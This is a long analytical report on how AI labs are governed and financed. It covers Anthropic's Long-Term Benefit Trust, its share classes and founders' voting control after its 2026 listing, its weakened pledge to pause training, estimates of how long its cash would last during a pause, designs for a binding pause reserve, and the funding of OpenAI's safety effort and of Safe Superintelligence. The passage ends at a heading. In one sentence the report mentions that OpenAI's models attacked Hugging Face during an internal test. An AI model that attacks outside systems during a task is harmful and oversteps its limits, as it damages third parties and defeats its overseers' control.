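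The trustees cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic. A spokesperson told reporters this soon after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, and said it would remain true once the trust had chosen three of the five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported that investors and clients were asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and that he told them it could not. His assurance was a little too strong, because a board can dismiss a chief executive, and a trust that chooses most of the board can choose directors willing to do so. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar episode at the company.

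### The stockholders' way out before the listing

Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and kept a way to change it. Most changes required the agreement of the trustees and either the stockholders or, until the trust could elect a majority of the board, the directors. But a large enough majority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. Anthropic did not publish the size of that majority, so the blogger's copy of the charter was the first public evidence of it. Stockholders could reach the required majority in two ways, both of which became harder a year after the trust gained its board majority.

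| Way to approve a change to the trust's powers | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups, all of which must agree | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round) and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
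| One combined vote of all voting shares, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |

The charter also required the approval of at least 75% of the board. With five directors that meant four, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have had to vote to weaken the body that elected them. This is technically consistent with the statement that stockholders could act without the trustees, because trustees and directors are different people, but the trust could replace directors who were about to vote to weaken it. On paper, its protection was much stronger than the word "failsafe" suggests. The blogger remained cautious because Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement, the trust's founding document, which could have contained an easier route. He later tentatively decided that the charter's thresholds were "super reasonable".

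In June 2026 Fortune (2026), citing a paper that compared OpenAI's structure with Anthropic's, called the investors' power to end the arrangement a "kill switch". Investors would probably have needed the founders' support to use it. One route required separate votes, which gave the founders a veto. The other was a combined vote, which holders of more than 15% of the votes could block. By September 2026 the seven founders held about 25% of the stock that now carries ordinary votes, according to prospectus figures collected by Financial Express. If they held a similar share of the votes under the old charter, they could have blocked the combined vote too.

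### The listing and the five classes of share

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026, which it said gave it the option of going public once regulators had finished their review. It released the public version on 26 October and set the final price at $83 a share on 18 November. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day.

The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold 956.35 million of them and existing holders sold the other 23.65 million, according to the pricing statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The seven founders made all of the existing holders' sales, each selling 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million. Anthropic received roughly $79 billion before fees. It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price, which brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic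 raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The private buyers included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The public bought only one of the company's five share classes. The table combines descriptions of the filing from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (which carries a Reuters report), and the blogger thezvi.

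| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the votes on general matters | Full | Does not convert or expire |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a limited set of special matters | None | When Class F ends |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | None | Once most of the co-founders have left |
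| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Full | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors, with generally no other vote | None | No set date, though the filing provides for its disappearance |

Anthropic's largest investors have no general votes. Amazon has 1.92 billion Class N shares and Google's parent, Alphabet, has 1.79 billion, together worth about $308 billion at the listing price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Both companies supply Anthropic and compete with it, so their lack of votes keeps two interested parties out of its elections, though they keep any influence they have as suppliers.

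If Amazon sold its holding on the open market, the shares would become Class A and gain votes. Founder LLC would keep its 50.1% of the votes, because Class A as a whole has 49.9% however many shares it contains. There are now roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares, judging from the founders' percentages, so another 1.92 billion would cut the weight of each existing share by about a fifth. Because the Class A total is fixed, the 980 million shares sold in the November public offering carry only about 6.5% of the votes on general matters.

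### Four founders out of seven

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Any four of them therefore control 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, need two more members to vote with them to form a majority.

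*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the founders' supervoting power was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Each founder's ordinary shares add another 1.6% of the vote. If all seven founders agree, they control about 61% of the votes on general matters while owning about 9% of the company. All other Class A holders together have about 39% of the votes.

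The Class F share lasts until most of the co-founders have left. Reuters' account does not give the exact number, which matters because only founders still with the company vote on how to use the share. If two left and the share continued, three of the remaining five could cast 50.1% of the general vote. When Class F ends, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, so that no single annual meeting can replace them all. In thezvi's reading, the trust will then run Anthropic.

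### Seven seats on the board

The trust has the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, and the founders' majority does not extend to these Class T directors. Stockholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, which the founders can decide. In 2023 the company promised later investors a director of their own, but the new structure appears to have no equivalent seat.

The trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to fill one of its four seats, which is apparently why thezvi calls that seat "trickier" than the others. At most listed companies, members of that committee must be independent of management. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee, so she helps decide whom the trust may appoint to that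 seat.

If the trust and the committee cannot agree on a candidate, the trust and the founders have three directors each. A tied vote fails, so the company continues what it was doing. In a dispute over whether to stop a training run, a tie favours the executives running it.

The trust was slow to fill its seats. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who followed the appointments on a discussion forum, noted that Anthropic first announced a trust-appointed majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. That was about 17 months after the trust gained the right to a majority. Kingston found it hard to tell who made up the majority, but thought the company was probably counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors, which would make the majority less independent than it sounded. Jay Kreps, the first director the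 trust had elected, resigned in May. By Kingston's count, that left three trust-appointed directors and three others, and he had seen no timetable for replacing Kreps.

The trustees have no stake in Anthropic, but some of the directors they elect do. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who serves as lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price. A charitable fund he established also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. The fund must give its money away, so Hastings would not gain personally, but he may still care how much it has to give. These sums are small compared with the founders' holdings of about $20 billion each, but Anthropic said in 2023 that companies pay directors in stock partly to align them with stockholders.

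### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. If so, Anthropic has replaced the old charter's arrangement, in which outside investors could take part in an override. It would have had to write a new rule in any case, because the old one counted votes by classes of preferred stock, which companies normally convert into common stock when they list.

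The share classes fit thezvi's reading. Class E shares vote only on special matters, and a change to the trust's powers is an obvious candidate. They would have little point if the founders could decide everything with their 50.1%. His wording also implies that the founders cannot overrule the trust by themselves. The filing does allow for the trust's power to end. According to The Standard, it sets out what happens if the Class T stock goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock, directors would have to follow the public benefit provisions.

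In its report on the filing, NDTV Profit says Class E has votes on "limited matters" but doesn't name them, and neither it nor Reuters gives the majority needed to change the trust. If founders and employees need only a simple majority of their combined votes, the trust depends on their goodwill. If they also need most of the other stockholders, the trust is about as secure as it was under the old charter.

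The board may also have to agree. Delaware law normally requires directors to propose a change to a company's charter before stockholders can vote on it, and the trust elects most of the directors. If Anthropic kept its old 75% rule, six of the seven directors would have to approve, including at least three of the four elected by the trust. Founders and employees could act without the board only if the charter already provided that their vote ends or limits the Class T rights. Without the text of that clause, the override thezvi describes is plausible but unconfirmed.

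According to thezvi, the number of Class E votes an employee gets is almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Pledging shares weakens the financial motive to overrule a trust that wants to slow down, but does not remove it, because a falling share price would also shrink the donations. A donor who hopes to pay for medical research, for example, has a good reason to want the shares to rise.

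### Who would win a dispute

If Anthropic's founders decided to pause and investors objected, the investors could not elect or remove any director against the founders' wishes, and the founders' side would win any general vote. Investors could sue, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and warned buyers in its filing that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times reported. Investors could also sell their shares and push down the price, but Anthropic recently raised $105 billion, so refusing it new money would not hurt the company for some time.

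The outcome of a dispute between the trust and the founders is harder to predict. If the trustees wanted a pause and Dario Amodei refused, they would first have to learn enough about the model to be sure a pause was needed, relying on information from the company. They would then have to persuade the trust's directors or replace them with people who agreed. A majority of the board could order the pause and dismiss Amodei if he resisted. But the founders choose three directors, the trust may be unable to fill its fourth seat without the nominating committee's consent, and the founders and employees may be able to take away all the trust's powers.

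Staff have influence even without such an override, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. Anthropic's founders include the heads of research and computing, and they have worked together for years, some for more than a decade. If the trust dismissed one of them, the others could leave with much of the senior staff, and the trustees would control a company that was losing its people to rivals. The trustees know this, so they would probably use their power only if the danger were plain enough to convince many employees as well.

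The founders could probably carry out a pause that the trust opposed. They run the company day to day, and the trust would have to remove the chief executive to restart the work. Trustees with no financial stake seem unlikely to go that far unless they believed that Anthropic had to stay at the frontier to keep less careful companies from leading it.

The arrangement is thus much better at protecting a pause the founders want than at forcing one on them, so the safety it provides depends mainly on whether they would choose to pause. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the company acknowledges in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders. It also describes the whole structure as having no direct precedent among public companies.

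### Who the trustees are

The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Kanika Bahl, of the development charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson, of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

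By the middle of 2026, according to Kingston, the trust had three trustees: Shah, its chair and the only one left of the original five; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they might represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but that nobody represented the danger of losing control of AI systems to the same degree. He quoted an earlier complaint that the trust's two AI safety experts had left and that it was putting people from outside the field on Anthropic's board. After reading the prospectus, thezvi made much the same criticism, calling the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

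Anthropic does not appear to have answered this directly. Its filing, as Financial Express summarised it, describes a trust of five independent people with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the trust had only three members and did not match that description. A better defence is that the trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models. In 2023 Anthropic expected them to stay out of day-to-day decisions and focus on long-range issues and extreme events. Experience of running large institutions under pressure is useful for that, and Bernanke has more of it than almost anyone. He has also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, so he is unlikely to dismiss the danger.

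This defence would be stronger if the directors had the missing expertise, but the trust has mostly chosen business leaders. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who worked in the first Trump White House. Both have managed large organisations, and Narasimhan's experience is more relevant than most executives' because his company has to prove to regulators that its drugs are safe before it can sell them. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas Kolter and Christiano, who sit on OpenAI's equivalent committee, both are. Reuters does not report that Anthropic's committee can halt a release.

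The number of trustees matters as much as their backgrounds. Only the board majority keeps the founders from having full control of Anthropic, and if the trust decides by majority vote, two trustees could choose that majority. Two people are easier to persuade than three out of five, and if one of them resigned in protest, the trust might struggle to act. Trustees elect their own successors, so the remaining members could fill the vacancies with AI safety experts at any time after consulting the company.

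### What the trust has done

The trust's only known decisions are appointments. It elected Kreps in May 2024, eight months after it was due to elect its first director, and later Hastings and Narasimhan. It has also replaced some of its own members. There is no public record of the trustees blocking, delaying or changing anything that Anthropic wanted to do. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, is known to have twice asked for a delay.

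The silence is weak evidence either way. A trust that elects directors would rarely need to overrule the company in public, because directors who know they can lose their seats may raise its concerns in private, and Anthropic could have changed its plans as a result without telling anyone. But the trust's delay in using its main power suggests that it was not a strong check on the company. For 17 months it could have chosen a majority of the board and did not, even though Anthropic warns that its technology could be catastrophic. The trustees may have been satisfied with the existing directors, but if they had expected to have to stop the founders at short notice, they would still have wanted their majority in place.

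## Money set aside for a pause: Anthropic's commitment and how far its cash would go

Anthropic would still owe rent on its chips and wages to its staff during a pause, whoever decided on it. The company raised this problem in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it means to have in place before it builds or releases more dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, and to do the same for a long delay between training a model and releasing it.

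### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. The company committed to stop building more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements of the level it was about to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy.

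Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better techniques. If a test showed warning signs of the next safety level before the safeguards for that level were ready, the company would stop training and investigate. If the warning was correct, training would resume only once Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If the company decided the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training.

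Anthropic said that during such a pause its partners would keep access to the models they already had, which would have passed their safety tests. The company would therefore still earn money.

The promise is weak as a financial commitment because Anthropic named no sum, no length of pause, no account and nobody to hold the money. It could have kept the promise with a large bank balance, with contracts that let it stop paying for computing power, or arguably with a plan to borrow. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer was to report each quarter to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on how well the company was keeping its commitments. The trustees could therefore have asked whether the finances would support a pause, but Anthropic did not promise to publish the answer. The board could also change the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its consent.

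### How the pledge to pause gave way

Anthropic's pledge survived several revisions of its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect that May still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

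Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone. The company also argued that a single developer could hardly meet the strictest safeguards in its earlier plans without coordination across the industry. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) again in April. The policy begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, but none of its headings concerns planning or paying for a pause.

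Kaplan's argument is reasonable, because a pause improves safety less when rivals carry on. But Anthropic had considered a version of it in 2023 and rejected it, wanting to avoid a race to the bottom. Its safety levels measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems. Anthropic explained in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its first policy made an exception for competitors only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Version 3.0 extended the exception from rogue states to any rival that is close behind.

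Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had seen an early draft of the new policy. He told TIME that he understood the change but feared that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually with no single moment to raise the alarm. A finance department also needs a fixed threshold to plan. If a company knows which test result will stop its training, it can estimate how long the safeguards would take to build and what the wait would cost. It has nothing definite to save for if it will instead weigh its lead over rivals when the time comes.

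The condition about rivals also makes saving less useful. A lab with a large lead needs a reserve least, because it keeps most of its customers during a pause and can raise money easily. The need is greatest when rivals are close behind and a pausing lab would lose customers fastest, but Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that position. The new wording still allows it to do so. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

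There is no public sign that Anthropic ever set money aside for a pause. Its prospectus would have been a natural place to mention a reserve, since investors would want to know if some of the company's cash was off limits. Anthropic told investors it would use the IPO proceeds for general corporate purposes, including computing infrastructure and hiring, and possibly for acquisitions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026).

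### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made a more precise promise the same year, in computing power instead of money. In July 2023 it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It announced a Superalignment team for this effort, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%.

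A promise that includes a number can thus fail as easily as one that doesn't. The phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount as of July 2023, so even if OpenAI had delivered it in full, it would have been a shrinking share of the company's chips as it bought more. OpenAI did not say how much of the total the team would receive in any given year, so its leaders could always postpone most of it. The chips also stayed in the company's common pool, where the research team had to compete for them with product launches that brought in revenue. Nobody outside the company had the right to check the allocation or complain about it.

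Anthropic's finance chief can similarly spend its cash on anything the board approves, and spending it on computing power will nearly always look better than leaving it idle.

### What Anthropic has and what it owes

Anthropic nevertheless had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, out of $141.1 billion it had raised, thezvi noted. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) found only two non-bank companies with larger reserves, Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Three months later Anthropic held $131.9 billion and had another $14.8 billion of credit available, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). Its operations had generated a net $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year.

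The underwriters of Anthropic's listing took up their option to buy 147 million extra shares, so the company received $91.6 billion from the public offering (Anthropic, 2026). The $26 billion private sale brought its proceeds to about $117.6 billion before costs. Adding these to the September balance gives $249.5 billion, nearly double that balance.

Against this, Anthropic has contracts for computing power, many of them take-or-pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the first amendment to the company's prospectus put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A later count came to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September. Estimates made before the amendment were lower, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing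 Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned against comparing them directly, because some count only fixed obligations and others include conditional spending.

| Supplier | Reported commitment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Equipment leases |
| Google | About $121 billion for cloud services | Payable "regardless of actual usage" |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Anthropic can cancel from 2027 with 90 days' notice |
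| Amazon | About $110 billion, until 2036 | Payable "regardless of actual usage" |
| Microsoft | About $31 billion | Payable "regardless of actual usage" |

Most of the amounts come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The Microsoft figure and the payment terms come from thezvi, and the details of the SpaceX and Amazon deals come from Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. It left both out of its total because those deals do not commit it to a fixed amount.

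These contracts are hard to reconcile with a promise to manage finances for a pause. Purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. Anthropic also added cash over those months, but it added obligations much faster. Rating agencies seem to have noticed the risk, since thezvi reports that the company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

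### How long the money would last

Anthropic has not published an estimate of how long it could survive a pause. The estimates below were calculated for this report from Anthropic's reported figures, and their assumptions could easily be wrong. They assume that Anthropic stops training new models after the third quarter of 2026, keeps selling its existing models, and receives no new funding.

Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out items such as a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, was $2.5 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). That is a margin of 15%, better than the 11% in early press reports, and it implies running costs of about $14.5 billion. The simplest case rounds this up to $15 billion a quarter and holds it there, while revenue halves every two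 quarters:

revenue in the nth quarter of the pause = $17.0 billion × 2^(−n/2)

Revenue is then $12.0 billion in the first quarter, $8.5 billion in the second, $6.0 billion in the third and $4.2 billion in the fourth. The shortfalls are $3.0 billion, $6.5 billion, $9.0 billion and $10.8 billion, or about $29 billion for the year. By the end of the eleventh quarter Anthropic has spent $125 billion of its $131.9 billion, and the rest runs out about halfway through the twelfth.

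Costs would probably rise above $15 billion a quarter, because Anthropic books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and much of it has yet to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once delivered, or nearly $26 billion a quarter. If total costs doubled to $30 billion a quarter from the start of the pause, the September cash would last about five and a half quarters.

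The payment schedule gives a less arbitrary figure. The $70.7 billion due in the first year averages $17.7 billion a quarter. The Tribune reported that about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, which leaves roughly $377 billion for the following 13 quarters, or $29 billion a quarter. Wages and other costs outside computing were a little under $5 billion in the third quarter. On this schedule, Anthropic would need about $22.7 billion a quarter in the first year of a pause and $34 billion a quarter afterwards.

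| Revenue | Costs | September cash ($131.9 billion) | With the listing ($249.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every two quarters | $15 billion a quarter | 11.5 quarters | 19.4 quarters |
| Halves every two quarters | $30 billion a quarter | 5.6 quarters | 9.6 quarters |
| Halves every two quarters | Contract schedule | 6.3 quarters | 9.8 quarters |
| Halves every two quarters | Contract schedule, with a fifth of compute cancelled | 7.3 quarters | 11.6 quarters |
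| Stays at $17 billion a quarter | Contract schedule | 10.4 quarters | 17.3 quarters |

The fourth row is based on a Reuters report, relayed by IBTimes UK, that Anthropic could not cancel or avoid paying about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total. If Anthropic could avoid a fifth of its compute payments, the September cash would last only about one quarter longer. The available credit would add perhaps half a quarter, provided the banks still let Anthropic draw on it.

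Anthropic could therefore afford a six-month pause, which would cost about $25 billion on the contract schedule, a tenth of what the company held after the listing. A year would cost about $60 billion. But a company would not spend all its cash on a pause. If the board kept half of the $249.5 billion to restart training and reassure suppliers, it would have to end the pause after about six quarters, when revenue would be only about an eighth of what it had been.

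As the last row shows, Anthropic would lose money on the contract schedule even if every customer stayed and spent the same amount, because it signed these contracts expecting to grow. Understanding AI calculated that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. A pause that only stopped revenue from rising would leave the company about $17 billion short each quarter from the second year.

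The assumption about revenue is the weakest part of the estimate. Its main support is Yeni Şafak's figure for the share of revenue from models under six months old, more than 80%. If customers left for rivals' new models as quickly as they now move to Anthropic's own, revenue would fall by 80% in half a year, which is much worse than halving. But the figure measures how eagerly customers upgrade, and some would keep an old model that still works rather than rebuild their software around a competitor's. Anthropic warned in its filing that customers could spend less or switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Muppidi and Hirsch noted that five customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, so a few customers' decisions could make a large difference either way.

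Revenue might rise early in a pause. Anthropic says customers want more than its computers can supply, and in the first half of 2026 it spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving them. Most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. A pause in training would free much of that capacity, which the company could use to serve customers it now turns away or to cut prices. It could also stop renting the short-term capacity that cost it $5.0 billion in the third quarter. These effects would help most in the first few months, before rivals' newer models drew customers away.

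### What would make a reserve binding

A reserve is a poor safeguard for a pause if the directors can later change their minds and spend the money on something else. No lab appears to have published a design for a reserve that would bind it, and the closest working models come from other industries. American nuclear power companies, for example, must show that they will be able to pay for dismantling their reactors. One method the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts is a fund kept separate from the company's assets and outside its administrative control.

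A separate account is the easiest part to copy, and after the listing Anthropic could afford one. A year's pause would cost $60 billion on the contract schedule, about half of what the listing raised. thezvi put the return on Anthropic's junior debt at about 8.5%, so if the reserve earned 4% in safe government bills, holding it instead of reducing such debt would cost $2.7 billion a year. Forgoing the computing power that the money could have bought would cost Anthropic more, and investors who paid for growth would notice.

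A fixed sum would also go out of date. Anthropic's purchase commitments rose nearly sixfold in nine months, so a reserve large enough at the end of 2025 would have been far too small by the following September. A useful rule would tie the reserve to the payments due over the next year, so that the company had to add to it when signing a large new contract. Each contract would then cost more at signing, when the company can still decide against it.

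The reserve would need a trigger. The 2023 policy offers one, which is met when a test shows that a model is close to the next safety level and the safeguards for that level are not ready. The reserve's founding document would have to define the trigger itself, because a reference to the company's current policy would be weak. The board replaced the 2023 policy less than two and a half years after adopting it. Someone would also have to judge whether the company had met the definition. Anthropic said in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, and Rijo noted that it based this on its own internal estimates. The company would have the same power over a reserve if its own staff judged whether the trigger had been met.

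A narrow trigger for releasing the money can miss real dangers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, with no new capability level to signal the danger. A broad trigger could let a company with a bad quarter call its slump a safety pause and draw on the money. It would be safer to let the trigger depend partly on judgement and to require proof that training has stopped, such as records of what the company's chips are doing.

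A bank can be trusted to hold the money and follow written instructions, but it cannot judge an AI model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right purpose, but it depends on the company for information, and the founders and employees may be able to overrule it. One option is for a bank to hold the money and release it when outside evaluators certify that the conditions are met. Anthropic has already agreed to let such evaluators work inside the company. They would need the right to see test results without asking permission, and the company should not be able to replace them during a dispute.

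A rule against spending the reserve on scaling is easy to evade. The company could leave the reserve untouched and borrow more against its other assets, or sign larger contracts because suppliers knew the reserve could cover them. The rule would therefore have to limit new commitments as well as withdrawals. During a pause, the reserve could pay for wages, safety work and existing contracts, but not for new training capacity. Safety research sometimes requires training models too, so the evaluators would have to decide which training qualifies, and a determined company could dispute their decision.

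Protection from creditors is the hardest legal problem. American companies often put executives' deferred pay into a rabbi trust, which stops later managers from withholding the money but leaves it open to the company's creditors in a bankruptcy. A pause reserve in that form would be safe if the directors changed their minds but would fail if the company ran out of cash. To put the money beyond creditors' reach, Anthropic would have to give it up for good. It would also have to do so while clearly solvent, because courts can undo a transfer that a failing company made for too little in return.

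Creditors might object less than one would expect. Under the contract schedule, payments for computing power would make up more than three-quarters of the company's costs in the first year of a pause. Much of the reserve would therefore go to Google, Amazon, Broadcom and the other suppliers, giving them good reason to support it. However, one supplier or group of bondholders could declare a default and claim the whole sum at once, when the reserve is meant to last a year. The contracts would therefore need a clause that prevents lenders and suppliers from treating a safety pause as a default while the reserve covers their payments on time.

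A lab negotiating such clauses could ask for the right to cancel or postpone payments during a pause, which would be cheaper than a reserve. Anthropic already has a version of this right in its SpaceX deal, which it can cancel on 90 days' notice. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2029, the full $120.5 billion would cost about $10 billion a quarter. That is around a third of the company's contracted computing costs from the second year, if the published totals count the whole deal. Cancelling the deal could extend Anthropic's runway as much as tens of billions of dollars in a locked account would.

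Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term capacity than for capacity it books years ahead, and part of that premium covers the freedom to stop buying at short notice. It expects to use more short-term capacity soon because it has unmet customer demand, not because it is preparing for a pause. A cloud company that has built a data centre for one customer has its own debts to repay, so it would probably want either a higher price or a strict limit on how often the customer could stop paying.

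## Safe Superintelligence: investors' money without a product

Much of the cost of a long pause for Anthropic would come from losing customers while still paying for computing power. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has no customers. Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, founded it in June 2024 with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They planned to rely on investors' money until they had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

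### The promise of June 2024

In the founding statement on its website, SSI promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It said that product cycles would not distract its staff and that its business model would leave safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", which the founders called scaling in peace.

A company free of "short-term" pressures such as quarterly sales targets can still have owners who expect an enormous profit at the end. The founders also said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They did not say how they would measure capabilities or safety, or what they would do if safety fell behind. So SSI promised not to sell anything early, but it did not promise to go slowly. Hetzner (2024) noted at the time that the founders had not explained how they would pay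 the bills or earn a return for investors, or whether they would cap profits as OpenAI then did.

### Three rounds of funding

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Venture capital firms, apparently including Sequoia Capital |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Led by Greenoaks |
| July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | Not published | Nvidia |

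The dates and amounts of the first two rounds come from Inc. Russia, which relayed a Bloomberg report. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* named Greenoaks as the leader of the second round and put the valuation at $30 billion, slightly below the figure Sutskever later used. Sequoia Capital says its partnership with the company began in 2024.

SSI has probably raised $8 billion in total. Sutskever confirmed the first $3 billion. The figure for the other $5 billion comes from unnamed people, including one briefed on the deal whom CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* quoted, because Nvidia and SSI called the chipmaker's investment "substantial" and gave no figure. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist also arrived at $8 billion. Lower totals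 mostly seem to leave out a round. For example, the $7 billion in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* equals the second and third rounds without the first.

### What the investors bought

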